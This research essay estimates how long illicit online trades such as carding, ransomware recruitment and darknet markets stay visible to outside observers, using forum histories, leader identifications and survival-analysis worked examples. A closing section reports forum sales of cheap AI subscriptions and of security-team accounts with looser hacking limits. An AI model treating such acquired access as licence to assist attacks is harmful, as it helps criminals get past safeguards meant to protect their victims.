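Chainalysis found wallets that had received large payments from several strains, including Dharma, Conti and BlackCat. After Conti closed in May 2022, its affiliates began working with Hive, LockBit and others, while its leader, known as "Stern", worked with at least four more strains. Coveware's Bill Siegel estimated that the core of the business was perhaps a couple of hundred people, who were "just repainting their get-away cars". Changing a strain's name can confuse victims and the police, but it does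 not by itself hide the payments.

The average of 70 days is also a poor guide to the largest groups. XSS deleted threads about LockBit in May 2021, and more than four years later, in September 2025, LockBit was advertising on Rehub under the same name.

More recent figures also suggest that the leading groups last longer than that average. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that ten groups accounted for 71% of the victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, after a period in which many small groups had split the trade. Qilin led for the third quarter in a row, and ZeroFox still ranked it first in early November. These figures measure market share, so they do not update the Chainalysis series, but Qilin has led for more than a year, much longer than 70 days.

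### Leaked chats described leaders without naming them

Leaks have occasionally let outsiders see inside these groups. Conti's chats leaked in early 2022 and, together with leaked messages from Trickbot, came to more than 60,000 messages. Black Basta's internal chats leaked in early 2025. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* analysed part of a leak that the administrator of The Gentlemen acknowledged on 4 May 2026, less than a year after the group appeared.

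SC Media's *Conti, Trickbot cybercrime group leader unmasked* credits the leaked Conti and Trickbot messages with exposing Stern's role as leader. But according to a WIRED passage quoted in OpenText Cybersecurity Community's *Ransomware kingpin Stern apparently IDed by German law enforcement*, his identity remained a mystery until German police named him in May 2025, at least three years after the leak.

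According to BleepingComputer, the police say Stern is Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian. He was among more than a dozen group members whom the authorities charged or sanctioned in 2023, when they thought he was only a senior figure, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*.

### Leaders named four to nine years after their groups began

German authorities named two more alleged leaders in early 2026. In January they accused Oleg Nefedov of founding and running Black Basta. *Former Conti member, now known as “Devman,” added to Interpol’s wanted list* (Dissent, 2026) reproduces an appeal for information in which Frankfurt prosecutors called him the group's ringleader. On 30 March the authorities published a wanted notice for Daniil Shchukin, whom they accuse of leading GandCrab and REvil under the name "UNKN".

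| Alleged leader | Group | Group began | German authorities named him as leader | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitaly Kovalev ("Stern") | Trickbot, later Conti | 2016 | May 2025 | 101 to 112 |
| Daniil Shchukin ("UNKN") | GandCrab, later REvil | January 2018 | March 2026 | 98 |
| Oleg Nefedov | Black Basta | 2022 | January 2026 | 37 to 48 |

The last column shows when the public learned the name, which can be years after investigators did. The US Justice Department had already named Shchukin in February 2023, 61 months after GandCrab appeared, when it tried to seize a cryptocurrency wallet it linked to him, which held more than $317,000. A speaker at a German hacker conference identified him as REvil's leader later that year. Nefedov's name was announced nearly a year after Black Basta's chats leaked, according to CyberScoop, but that timing does not prove he was identified through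 the leak.

Shchukin's case also shows that public posts can reveal little about who wrote them. UNKN was one of the most visible people in the trade. He announced on a forum that he had deposited $1 million there, and he gave an interview to the security company Recorded Future. Yet Krebs on Security found little that connected Shchukin to UNKN's forum accounts, and far more that connected him to "Ger0in", a hacker who was active in 2010 and 2011 and sold access to infected computers. By the time Shchukin was running a ransomware group, he seems to have learned to keep his real identity separate.

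All three men are probably in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest them. Late identification can matter more for people who live elsewhere. Karen Vardanyan, whom prosecutors called a core member of the Ryuk group, was living in Kyiv when police arrested him, and Ukraine extradited him to the US in July 2025. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in September 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence*). In November, four and a half years after Conti closed, Ukrainian police arrested four more people whom they link to the group (Marchive, 2026, *Ransomware : coup de filet contre les anciens de Conti*).

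### Old mistakes by the leader of a new group

The Gentlemen began in mid-2025, but the traces that may identify its administrator are much older. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’*, traced one of the administrator's nicknames, "Hastalamuerte", to forum accounts from 2019 and 2020. In April 2020 the user posted a Telegram contact name on the forum Nulled. A company that indexes leaked data linked that Telegram account to a Russian phone number, and records from hacked government databases linked the number to a man in Izhevsk. Two of the administrator's later forum registrations, in 2022 and 2025, also came from IP addresses in Izhevsk.

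Krebs is a journalist, and the man he identified did not answer his requests for comment. Wrong entries in the leaked databases could have led Krebs to the wrong person, although the Izhevsk addresses are separate evidence. But whoever wrote Hastalamuerte's posts was clearly a beginner. In June 2020 Hastalamuerte joined an online course in hacking tools and wrote openly about struggling to use them.

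Six years passed between the Telegram contact and Krebs's article, compared with two years in the Silk Road and AlphaBay cases. An observer who started collecting when The Gentlemen first appeared would have been five years too late to record that post. Krebs could use such old material because several companies had been archiving forums and leaked databases long before anyone knew which users would matter.

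## Why illicit communities close themselves off, and why they rarely close completely

Outsiders lost much of their view of card sellers after about 41 months and of ransomware recruitment after about 72, but they could still read drug listings after nearly 15 years. Police have pursued all three trades, so fear of arrest can't explain the difference by itself. The trades also differ in how many strangers they need. A drug market needs thousands of customers, while a ransomware group may need only a handful of good affiliates.

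### Why criminals meet where others can see them

People who meet online to commit crimes usually don't know each other's names. Lusthaus (2012), in *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, points out that they collaborate widely, although one would expect them to act alone. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, draws on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals, and attributes this partly to a move from chat rooms to forums. In the 1990s criminals met mainly in chat rooms. One veteran told him that these kept no record of conversations, so a buyer could not look up how a seller had behaved before. Forums stored the posts, which made trade between strangers possible because a nickname could acquire a reputation, and these records later helped investigators too.

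*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, argues from the chat-room markets that trade works badly without such records. Sellers there offered stolen card numbers for as little as 50 cents, even when the account behind the card held thousands of dollars. Herley and Florêncio think buyers paid so little because they could not tell honest sellers from "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing or sell worthless data.

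They apply a model that the economist George Akerlof illustrated with used cars. Suppose the quality of the goods, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q if they could see the quality. At a price p, only goods of quality p or lower are for sale, so their average quality is p/2 and buyers will pay at most 0.75p, which is always less than the price. As a result, nobody trades, even though buyers value every item more than its seller does.

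Some trade survives despite the rippers, who act like a tax on it. In one worked example, a card number costs $3.50 and a genuine one brings in $35 on average. A buyer who wants to double his money needs an average return of $7, so he will pay this price if one number in five is genuine. Out of 1,000 sales at that rate, rippers would receive $2,800 and honest sellers $700. The figures are illustrative, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale. But anyone with reliable partners saves money by going back to them instead of to the open market.

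Forums reduce this tax. Yip, Webber and Shadbolt (2013), in *Trust among Cybercriminals?*, worked with the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency and read what members of defunct carding forums had written to one another. They wanted to know why carders kept returning to forums, from Shadowcrew to CardersMarket and DarkMarket, when police kept breaking into them. Their explanation comes down to four functions:

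- **Control and coordination.** Administrators run a hierarchy like Shadowcrew's and ban people who cheat.
- **Social networking.** Members exchange tutorials, gossip and warnings, and so find people to work with.
- **Less doubt about identity.** Years of stored conversation help members judge whether someone is a real carder, a ripper or a police officer.
- **Less doubt about quality.** Trusted members review the goods, as they did on Shadowcrew, and traders can use escrow.

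In one review, the tester used a seller's card data to request cash advances of at least $1,000 each. He reported that the decline rate seemed lower than the 20% other sellers quoted.

Disputes also leave detailed records. A former Ukrainian police officer told Lusthaus that people who bring a complaint on Russian-language forums usually post chat logs as evidence for an arbitrator. Other members can therefore end up reading conversations that began in private. Escrow also costs money, usually 3 to 5% of the deal according to Lusthaus's interviewees and 5 to 10% according to Yip and colleagues. Partners who already trust each other can avoid the fee and keep their dealings out of other members' view.

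### Keeping strangers out costs business

The administrator of one forum that Yip and colleagues read said he hoped to close registration permanently, because banned rippers kept coming back under new names. A member objected that the forum would then get no new sellers or ideas. The administrator replied that the current closure was temporary, and was there because teenagers were flooding the forum with basic questions after the Russian magazine *Hacker* published a special issue on carding. Anyone with experience could still apply to him by email.

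Nobody in that exchange mentioned the police. Vetting is therefore poor evidence that a community fears investigators, since the community may only be trying to keep out cheats and beginners. Vetting also affects some observers more than others. Lusthaus notes that a $100 fee can be enough to deter novices. An undercover officer can probably pay it, but some security companies forbid their staff to give criminals any money, so the police could have access to a forum that those companies cannot observe.

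Darkode, an English-language hacking forum that ran from 2008 until police closed it in 2015, shows how loose vetting can be. It began as a very small, invitation-only group. As it grew, its administrators created several levels of membership, partly to admit more people. Lusthaus reports that the criminologist Benoît Dupont and colleagues studied 344 applications and found that about 95% of those with a known outcome succeeded. This figure overstates how open the forum was, because nearly all applicants already had a sponsor, but members rarely rejected applicants who had one.

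High-level sellers on Darkode could use more exclusive sections, but many preferred the entry-level market because it had more customers. An observer with the lowest level of access could therefore have seen some of the best sellers.

### What makes a community withdraw, and what shows beforehand

A takedown is the hardest trigger to predict, because police hide their preparations. The arrest of a senior member sometimes gives warning. CarderPlanet's leaders closed their forum soon after one such arrest, but Albert Gonzalez's arrest in 2003 stayed secret so that he could inform on Shadowcrew. The takedown of one site also warns people on neighbouring sites. Yip and colleagues expect members of a closed forum to carry on by email and chat with the contacts they made there. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that some established traders will move out of view after a raid, but not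 that the whole trade will.

A public scandal is easier to notice. XSS banned ransomware adverts six days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which gave anyone following the news time to copy the old threads. Other scandals have led to little more than talk. In October 2019, around the time a breach of the card shop BriansClub made headlines, a user of the carding forum Omerta advised others to "better use a private vendor". ReliaQuest thought the breach might have made suppliers of stolen cards wary of such shops. But the shops survived, and Outpost24's 2025 list of prominent ones included 11 of them. A scandal is therefore a reason to make copies, though it doesn't reliably predict that a community will close.

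Forum members routinely post warnings about suspected infiltration, and most of these warnings mean little. Yip and colleagues quote a post in which a member reported that officers had visited a friend at work and asked him to help with a sting on the forum. The member advised everyone to avoid new partners. ReliaQuest found that membership kept rising even though users knew the police were present.

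Administrators' actions are a better guide to whether a forum is closing itself off than members' statements. When Darkode's administrators suspected that police and security researchers had infiltrated the forum, they began banning accounts they didn't trust, and a later administrator took personal control of invitations. Such measures are strong signs that a forum is closing, although an observer may learn of the bans when his own account is removed. Darkode kept operating despite these measures until the police shut it down.

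The fourth trigger is having enough partners. In May 2019 a recruiter called "Unknown" deposited more than $130,000 on two forums to show that he was serious about a new ransomware programme, which became REvil. "Five affiliates more can join the program and then we'll go under the radar," he wrote, according to Krebs on Security (2019). But the group's $1 million forum deposit in 2020 was part of a drive to recruit more affiliates, according to IBM's *The Sodinokibi chronicles* (Sodinokibi is another name for REvil). REvil announced an end to its forum adverts only after the bans of May 2021.

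Retirement announcements are also unreliable signs of withdrawal. GandCrab's developers announced their retirement on 31 May 2019, and the security company Sophos wrote that they seemed to return almost immediately as REvil. Unknown had made his first deposits in the first half of May, so an observer on those forums could have seen the successor recruiting before the announcement. A more reliable sign is that a group stops advertising but keeps attacking, though this is visible only after the group has left the forums.

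These warnings leave too little time to build a monitoring programme, so they are useful mainly to one that is already running and can copy a site immediately.

### Do police and publicity cause the darkness?

If raids and news stories drive criminals into hiding, the periods measured for carding and ransomware show how long the authorities or the press took to react, rather than natural lifespans. This objection is serious because the carding period ends with the Shadowcrew raids in October 2004, and the ransomware period ends with the reaction to the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. If the Secret Service had raided Shadowcrew a year earlier, the carding figure might well have been 29 months instead of 41.

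Lusthaus gives the best evidence for the objection. After people learned that an FBI agent had been running DarkMarket, many experienced criminals avoided large open forums and looked for smaller groups whose members knew one another. He thinks the loss of trust did more damage than the arrests. Small groups could still work together, but large-scale cooperation became harder.

The drug trade is the main evidence against complete closure, since its users kept moving to other open markets. The sociologist Ladegaard writes in *Open Secrecy* that after Silk Road closed, they also set up websites to share information. He calls the result "open secrecy", a trade spread over many sites where anyone can check a pseudonym but real identities stay hidden. In an interview about his 2025 book for HKU Bulletin's *The Thriving Dark Web*, he said that catching one big player or market no longer really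 matters, because people have learned to work together across sites.

Hacking forums have also reopened in public after police action. Sanchez Martine (2026), in *Active dark web monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI*, traces two of them:

| Forum | Police action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| RaidForums | Seized in April 2022 | BreachForums replaced it |
| BreachForums | Founder arrested in early 2023 | New administrators moved it to other servers |
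| BreachForums | Web addresses seized in May 2024 | Back on the ordinary web within weeks |
| DaMaGeLaB | Administrator arrested in 2017 | Reopened as XSS in late 2018 |
| XSS | Administrator arrested and main address seized in July 2025 | Still reachable at other addresses |

Sanchez Martine, an engineer at Google, argues that a well-known forum name is so valuable that administrators restore the site quickly, even at some risk to their anonymity. Google sells dark web monitoring and so benefits if people believe that forums always return, but the dates support his claim. They don't show who came back, though, and Europol reports that users have been leaving BreachForums and XSS for invitation-only spaces, so a reopened forum may have lost its most careful members.

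Police can even leave a forum open. ReliaQuest reports that criminals believe some forums stay open only because investigators find them useful for gathering evidence.

The effect of enforcement is hard to separate from the effect of growth. A forum that gets bigger attracts police, reporters and rippers at about the same time, and its members meet more people they could continue dealing with in private. Isolating the effect of a raid would require comparing raided forums with unraided ones of similar size and age, which none of these studies does. Lusthaus suggests that openness may rise and fall in cycles, depending on what the police are doing.

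Police action and publicity therefore probably affect when a community withdraws, while its need for strangers limits how far it can withdraw. The 41 and 72 months are best read as the time until the first major shock, and a new trade that makes headlines in its first year could stay open for much less time. Observers might also shorten the window if they publish their findings or make arrests, but quietly saving public posts gives nobody a reason to leave. Because communities reopen, an observer who misses the first open period may get another chance to study prices and methods, though the founders' earliest posts could be gone by then.

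### Newcomers still have to advertise

Established criminals need public markets less. One former cybercriminal told Lusthaus that when he needed a service he first asked people he already worked with, and used forums only as a last resort. A reputation can also get a criminal into forums that would refuse others. Darkode's administrators admitted a well-known hacker called "J.P. Morgan" even though doing so broke the forum's rules.

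Newcomers have no such contacts or reputation, and a forum review is their fastest way to win strangers' trust, according to Yip and colleagues. The same divide appeared among ransomware groups after the bans of May 2021, when only the larger ones had enough affiliates to fall back on.

Lusthaus divides the underground into four layers. The first two, open forums and vetted forums, often have hundreds or thousands of members each. The third is private chat groups with perhaps tens of members, and the fourth is people who work together in person, sometimes in an ordinary office. A criminal can be active in several layers at once, so someone who moves most of his business into private chats may still advertise on a forum.

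Outsiders therefore see an unrepresentative sample of the trade. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the open chat-room markets were mostly for beginners, people with few skills and the rippers who preyed on them, while organised gangs probably made most of the money elsewhere. Estimates of a trade's size based on its public adverts can be far too high, because many adverts are fraudulent, or far too low, because many real deals are never advertised.

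This bias can help attribution, since some beginners later become important. The administrator of The Gentlemen was probably one of them. But people who are new to a market are not always new to crime. Unknown arrived with $130,000 and, if the German authorities are right about who he was, at least a year's experience of running GandCrab. A new trade started by veterans may have no careless early period, and may even be closed from the start, as Darkode was.

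Experienced criminals still have to tell strangers how to reach them. In April 2026, someone called "pepela" sought a service on the forum Exploit that could send up to a million emails, and gave a contact code for the encrypted messenger Tox. Sanchez Martine reports that Google's AI tool used this code, and another from a messenger called Session, to link pepela to "Spirigatito", who sold huge sets of stolen personal data on BreachForums and DarkForums. The match doesn't name the accounts' owner, and it was possible only because he bought and sold under separate names but used the same contact details for both.

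## Calculating the length of the window

The histories of the three trades gave two finished periods, 41 months for carding and 72 for ransomware recruitment, and one unfinished period of at least 179 months for darknet markets. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, can include the unfinished period, which an ordinary average cannot do because the final length is unknown. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to how long publicly known security flaws last in software projects.

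### The survival curve and the hazard rate

A survival curve shows the estimated share of cases still open after each length of time. It starts at 100% and steps down whenever a case ends. The hazard rate is the risk that a case ends in the next period, given that it has lasted this long.

The EMCDDA timeline of darknet markets is large enough to show how both work. It groups 103 markets by age and names the 14 that were still open in mid-2017, which is enough to work out how many had closed at each age.

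| Year of life | Markets that reached it | Closed during it | Still open, at this age | Risk of closing during it | Share that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 103 | 71 | 7 | 71% | 29% |
| Second | 25 | 11 | 2 | 46% | 16% |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 3 | 57% | 7% |

The 14 open markets are censored cases. Each had completed only part of its current year, so it counts as half a market for that year in the table. For the first year, this means dividing 71 closures by 99.5 markets instead of 103.

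The last column is the product of the yearly survival rates. About 29% of markets survived the first year, and 54% of those that began the second year survived it, so 16% survived both.

Counting the 14 markets still open in mid-2017 as if they had closed then would put the share that outlasted their first year at 24%, and excluding them would put it at 20%. Both methods of handling these censored cases make markets look shorter-lived than they were.

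When the dates are more exact, statisticians do the same multiplication at every ending instead of once a year. This is the Kaplan-Meier formula:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every ending up to time t

S(t) is the share of cases still open at time t. For each ending, n is the number of cases under observation just before it, and d is the number that end at that moment. A censored case counts towards n until the last date anyone saw it open, and it never counts towards d.

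### First example: six darknet markets

The six markets that Wang and colleagues crawled in 2021 and 2022 all closed, so none of their lifespans is censored. The table gives their ages in months.

| Market | Age at first crawl | Age at closure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel Marketplace | 9 | 18 | Exit scam |
| Tea Horse Road | 15 | 19 | Police |
| Dark0de Reborn | 11 | 21 | Exit scam |
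| White House Market | 21 | 26 | Voluntary |
| Monopoly Market | 27 | 29 | Police |
| Versus | 26 | 33 | Voluntary |

When calculated only from the ages at closure, the survival curve drops by a sixth at each closure. It stays at exactly half from month 21 to month 26, and taking the midpoint, as is usual, gives a median of 23.5 months.

That figure looks fairly precise. If the six markets were a random sample, the true median would fall outside their range of 18 to 33 months only if all six were on the same side of it, which has a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3%. Yet most markets in the EMCDDA timeline had lasted less than a year, so the long lifetimes of these six are unlikely to be due to chance.

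Late entry explains part of the gap, because all six had to survive until their first crawl. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024), a tutorial for medical researchers, measures this effect with simulated patients. Their true median survival was 25 years, but 42% of them died before follow-up began. Ignoring late entry gave an estimated median of 31 years, and correcting for it gave 24.

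The correction changes only n. A market counts towards n from its age at the first crawl instead of from its launch, because nobody could have seen it close before then. At month 18, when Cartel closed, the crawlers had data on three markets of that age: Cartel, Tea Horse Road and Dark0de. The formula gives 1 − 1/3, or 67%. At month 19, one of the remaining two closed, which halves the curve to 33%.

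### The tie at month 21

Dark0de closed at 21 months, the same age at which White House Market entered the data. If White House Market is counted at that age, n is 2 and the curve falls to 17%. If not, n is 1, the term in brackets is 1 − 1/1 = 0, and the curve falls to zero.

Statisticians use both rules. In *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests for the k-sample problem*, Lago, Pardo-Fernández and de Uña-Álvarez (2026) define n to include a case entering at that exact moment. They point out that survfit, a common function in the statistical language R, excludes such a case.

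More exact dates do not break the tie, because Wang and colleagues give only the month of each launch. White House Market was between 20.5 and 21.5 months old at its first crawl, and Dark0de was between about 20.7 and 21.9 months old when it closed, so either age could be the lower one.

| Month | Market that closes | No correction | Corrected, tie not counted | Corrected, tie counted | Tie counted, one added to n |
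|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Cartel Marketplace | 83% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| 19 | Tea Horse Road | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 21 | Dark0de Reborn | 50% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 26 | White House Market | 33% | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| 29 | Monopoly Market | 17% | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 33 | Versus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The survival estimate of zero at month 21 can't be right, because White House Market, Monopoly and Versus all lasted longer. Because the estimate is a product, it stays at zero once any factor is zero. Lago and colleagues call such a point a "hole" and note that holes are a problem only in small samples.

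They describe two fixes. The first starts the curve after the last hole. Here that would leave only Monopoly and Versus, and it would measure only how much longer a market lasts once it has survived 26 months. The second, which they adopt, adds one to n at every closure. The last column of the table shows the result. This avoids the false zero, but it implies that 7% of markets are still open after month 33, when all six had closed.

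### What the failed correction shows

Even with the tie counted, the corrected curve is probably much too low. It shows 17% of markets lasting more than two years, while the uncorrected curve shows 50%. In the EMCDDA data, 54% of markets that lasted one year also lasted two. The correction method is sound, but it seems to have made the estimate less accurate. This is only a rough check, because the EMCDDA markets are from an earlier period.

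One reason is that few markets were under observation at each age. *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards* reports the same problem in simulations that began with 1,000 people. When very few were under observation early, a handful of early deaths made the whole survival curve far too low.

The other reason is that Wang and colleagues selected markets that had already closed. The six therefore exclude any market they were crawling that stayed open, which would have raised n without adding a closure. The formula corrects for late entry, which makes lifetimes look too long, but not for this selection, which makes them look too short.

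There is so little data that a simpler calculation gives two answers that differ by a factor of four. If the hazard rate is the same at every age, we can estimate it by dividing the number of closures by the total time under observation. The six markets existed for a combined 146 months, and six closures in that time is a risk of about 4% a month, or an average lifetime of 24 months. But Wang and colleagues observed them for only about 37 of those months, and six closures in 37 months is a risk of 16% a month, or an average lifetime of about six months.

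The corrected curve also does not cover a market's first nine months, because the youngest market was nine months old when crawling began. Most darknet markets in the EMCDDA timeline closed before that age or soon after it.

### Second example: three ecosystems

Site lifetimes do not measure the observation window, and a larger sample of sites or brands would not fix this. *Unveiling Dynamics and Patterns* (2024) mentions more than 10,000 ransomware strains in the first half of 2022. Data on that many strains would give a very precise estimate of how long a strain lasts, but ransomware continued after individual strains disappeared.

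There are only three cases for whole ecosystems. Carding ends at month 41, when all three are under observation, so the curve falls to 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Ransomware recruitment ends at month 72, when two are still under observation, so the curve falls by half to 33%. Darknet markets are censored at month 179, which does not change the curve. The median is the first month at which the curve is at or below 50%, which is month 72.

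That result uses Tox as the start of ransomware-as-a-service. Starting with GandCrab instead shortens the window to 40 months. The first two endings then fall at months 40 and 41, and the median drops to 41.

| Months since the start | Share still open, RaaS from Tox | Share still open, RaaS from GandCrab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 67% |
| 41 to 71 | 67% | 33% |
| 72 to 179 | 33% | 33% |
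| After 179 | Unknown | Unknown |

A single decision about one start date moves the median by 31 months, and both starting points are defensible.

The median would be the same whether the darknet markets had gone dark in month 80 or stayed open for another century. The average depends on when they end, so it can't be calculated yet. Leaving them out because they are unfinished would be a mistake, since the other two alone would give a lower median of 56.5 months.

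If the risk of an ending is constant, two endings in 292 months of observation (41 + 72 + 179) imply a risk of about 0.7% a month, and half of all ecosystems would still be open after 101 months. This result depends heavily on whether new trades resemble drug markets, because most of the 292 months come from the darknet markets. It also depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk, which nothing in the three histories supports.

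### How wide the uncertainty is

Software usually calculates the margin of error around a survival curve with Greenwood's formula. For three ecosystems, the formula gives impossible ranges for the share still open, from 13% to 120% just after month 41 and from −20% to 87% just after month 72. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* warns that the formula also understates uncertainty in small samples.

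An exact method avoids both problems. When no case is censored, the right interval is the one for a simple proportion, according to *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, a paper on software for small samples. No ecosystem is censored before month 179, so this interval applies to both steps. The table uses the Tox start and a 95% confidence level.

| Time | Still open | Estimate | 95% interval |
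|---|---|---|---|
| Just after month 41 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Just after month 72 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |

Three cases are therefore consistent with nine in ten trades staying open for more than six years, and with almost none doing so. If GandCrab is taken as the start, the second row applies from month 41 onwards.

The median is just as uncertain. There is a one in eight chance that all three windows are longer than the true median, and the same chance that all three are shorter, so the range from 41 months to 179 or more contains the true median only 75% of the time.

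For planning, the risk of an unusually short window matters more than the median. If a fourth trade comes from the same population as the other three, each of the four is equally likely to have the shortest window, so there is a 25% chance that the new trade's window will be shorter than the other three. This estimate assumes that the four trades are a fair sample and independent of one another, which is doubtful, but it doesn't depend on how window lengths are distributed.

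### Famous cases are a biased sample

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz describe a study that found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But the winners had to live long enough to win, and a later analysis that accounted for this found no significant difference.

People have written histories of carding, darknet markets and ransomware because these trades lasted long enough to do serious harm and produce court cases. A trade that moved into private chats after three months would have left few records and would be missing from any list built from well-known cases. This is another case of late entry, but no formula can correct it here because nobody knows how many such trades there were. The windows for these three trades are therefore probably longer than typical.

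Fame can also bias estimates towards short windows, if attention drives a trade into hiding while obscure trades stay in the open for longer. But the bias towards long windows is more dangerous, because an observer who expects 41 months and gets six loses far more than one who expects 41 and gets 80.

Even careful monitoring programmes have a milder version of this bias. NDARC, an Australian drug research centre, has collected weekly data on darknet markets since 2013, but only on English-language markets with at least 100 listings. A market that closed before reaching 100 listings would not appear in the data.

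### The cases share people and forums

The exact intervals assume that the cases are independent, but the three trades share some people and forums. Luckbox's *Darkest Markets* reports that Verto, who founded the darknet market Evolution, had previously run the Tor Carding Forum. Some card traders used XSS, the forum whose ban on ransomware adverts ends the 72-month period. People can therefore learn from a raid in one trade and change how they behave in another.

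Individual markets are even more closely connected. Users moved between three of the six markets in the first example, from White House Market to Dark0de Reborn and then to Versus. Wang and colleagues think that such an influx raises the next market's risk of closing, because the market grows quickly and attracts attention. The EMCDDA timeline lists Cannabis Road, Cannabis Road 2 and Cannabis Road 3 as separate markets, though they may have been one business that kept reopening.

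Connected cases each add less information than independent ones, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table, which already cover almost the whole range of possible values. Three connected ecosystems may provide no more information than two independent ones.

### Several kinds of ending compete

Markets can close in several ways, and one kind of closure prevents the others. The police closed two of the six markets in the first example, Tea Horse Road at 19 months and Monopoly at 29. Treating the other four as censored would overstate the chance of a police closure. Five markets were still open just before month 19 and two just before month 29, so the formula would give a survival figure of 4/5 × 1/2, or 40%. That implies a 60% chance of a police closure within 29 months, but the police closed only a third of the markets.

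The error comes from treating exit scams as censoring. A censored market may still be raided after observation ends, but a market whose operators have closed it and taken the money cannot be. The correct method is to multiply the risk of a police closure at each date by the share of markets that had not yet closed for any reason, then add the results. This gives 5/6 × 1/5 at month 19 plus 2/6 × 1/2 at month 29, or 33%.

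This mistake can have a large effect in real research too. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which the estimated chance of relapse within five years was 52% when the researchers treated deaths as censored, and 32% when they handled deaths correctly.

An ecosystem can also end without going dark, which is a competing event. For example, it can shrink because the crime stops being profitable, as may be happening to carding now. Treating a trade that dies out while still observable as censored would wrongly imply that it would eventually have gone dark.

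### Choosing the end date afterwards

Anyone choosing an end date for carding today already knows about the Shadowcrew raids, and a dramatic event with an exact date is a natural choice. The main figures also combine losses of different kinds of information: sellers' identities for carding, plain recruitment adverts for ransomware and readable listings for darknet markets. The table shows how the median changes under other choices, all taken from the dated entries for the three trades.

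| Choice | Carding | RaaS | Darknet markets | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figures | 41 | 72 | At least 179 | 72 |
| RaaS from GandCrab | 41 | 40 | At least 179 | 41 |
| RaaS from GandCrab, carding from Boa Factory | At least 58 | 40 | At least 179 | At least 58 |
| First notable loss of any kind | 37 to 39 | 72 | 103 | 72 |
| Loss of all public adverts and listings | At least 290 | At least 132 | At least 179 | None |

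The fourth row is the most consistent test of the 72-month figure because it applies one rule to all three trades, and the median is still 72 months. This offers limited reassurance, because the median in that row is the ransomware window, and it would fall to 40 months if that window started with GandCrab.

In the last row no case has ended, so the curve stays at 100% and has no median. An observer who needs only prices, methods and the names of active groups has so far been able to get them in all of these trades. The choice of what to observe therefore affects the estimated window more than any of the statistical corrections does.

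The best way to avoid choosing a convenient date is to write down the rule for when the window ends before looking at the history. For example, the window might end in the first month when a new account with no sponsor can read fewer than half of the known sellers' adverts. Two people could then date each case separately and compare their answers.

### Further cases that would help

With six independent ecosystems instead of three, the range from the shortest window to the longest would contain the true median 97% of the time instead of 75%. Three more histories would therefore be worth collecting, even if the longest of the six windows were still censored.

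DDoS-for-hire services, which flood a website with traffic to knock it offline for a fee, would be a good market to use for this calculation. They sell to large numbers of inexperienced customers, so they would test whether markets that depend on many strangers stay in the open, as drug markets have. Victims and network companies can also count attacks independently of adverts. If adverts became rarer while attacks did not, the trade would probably have moved out of view.

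Shops that sell stolen logins would be useful too, but they would add less independent information because they resemble the automated card shops and probably share some of their suppliers and customers. A trade that failed early or began in private would add more than either, but would be much harder to document.

Each new case would need the date of the first public post or sale, and a separate date for each kind of loss. It would also need the date when observers first noticed the trade, which is needed to correct for late entry, and the last date when someone confirmed the trade was still visible. A list of the main forums and known operators would show how far the case overlaps with others.

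Collecting data from the start is better than correcting it afterwards. *Darknet Market Archives 2013-2015*, by Branwen, Christin and Décary-Hétu, is a model for this. It contains weekly or even daily copies of the English-language markets that could be found, so new markets could enter the collection soon after opening, including many that soon failed.

Researchers are unlikely to get samples as large as survival analysis works best with. Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* studied 822 exchanges, 40% of which had shut down, and that was enough to compare the risks of different kinds of exchange. It would take about 100 independent cases to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of ecosystems still open at a given age, and there may never have been that many separate illicit trades online.

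## What can be seen of AI agent misuse in 2026

The illicit trade around AI is a possible fourth case for the survival curve, though it would be a censored one because outsiders could still observe much of it in 2026. Sellers advertise accounts, chatbots and custom software on some of the forums where ransomware groups once recruited. Most of their customers seem to want help with routine work such as writing, coding and faking identities. An agent carried out most of the attack in only a few known cases.

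### What criminals buy

Many criminals want the same AI models as everyone else, but more cheaply or with fewer restrictions. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a seller on the forum Exploit who offered Google accounts in June 2025. Each came with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month, and he charged $80.

Some AI companies give vetted security teams accounts with looser limits on hacking tasks, and criminals want those too. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who first charged $140 for such an account and later up to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, and some other offers are fake. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports a clear increase in 2026 in scammers who pretended to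 resell access to Claude, Anthropic's model. The old chat rooms for stolen cards had similar scammers, known as "rippers".

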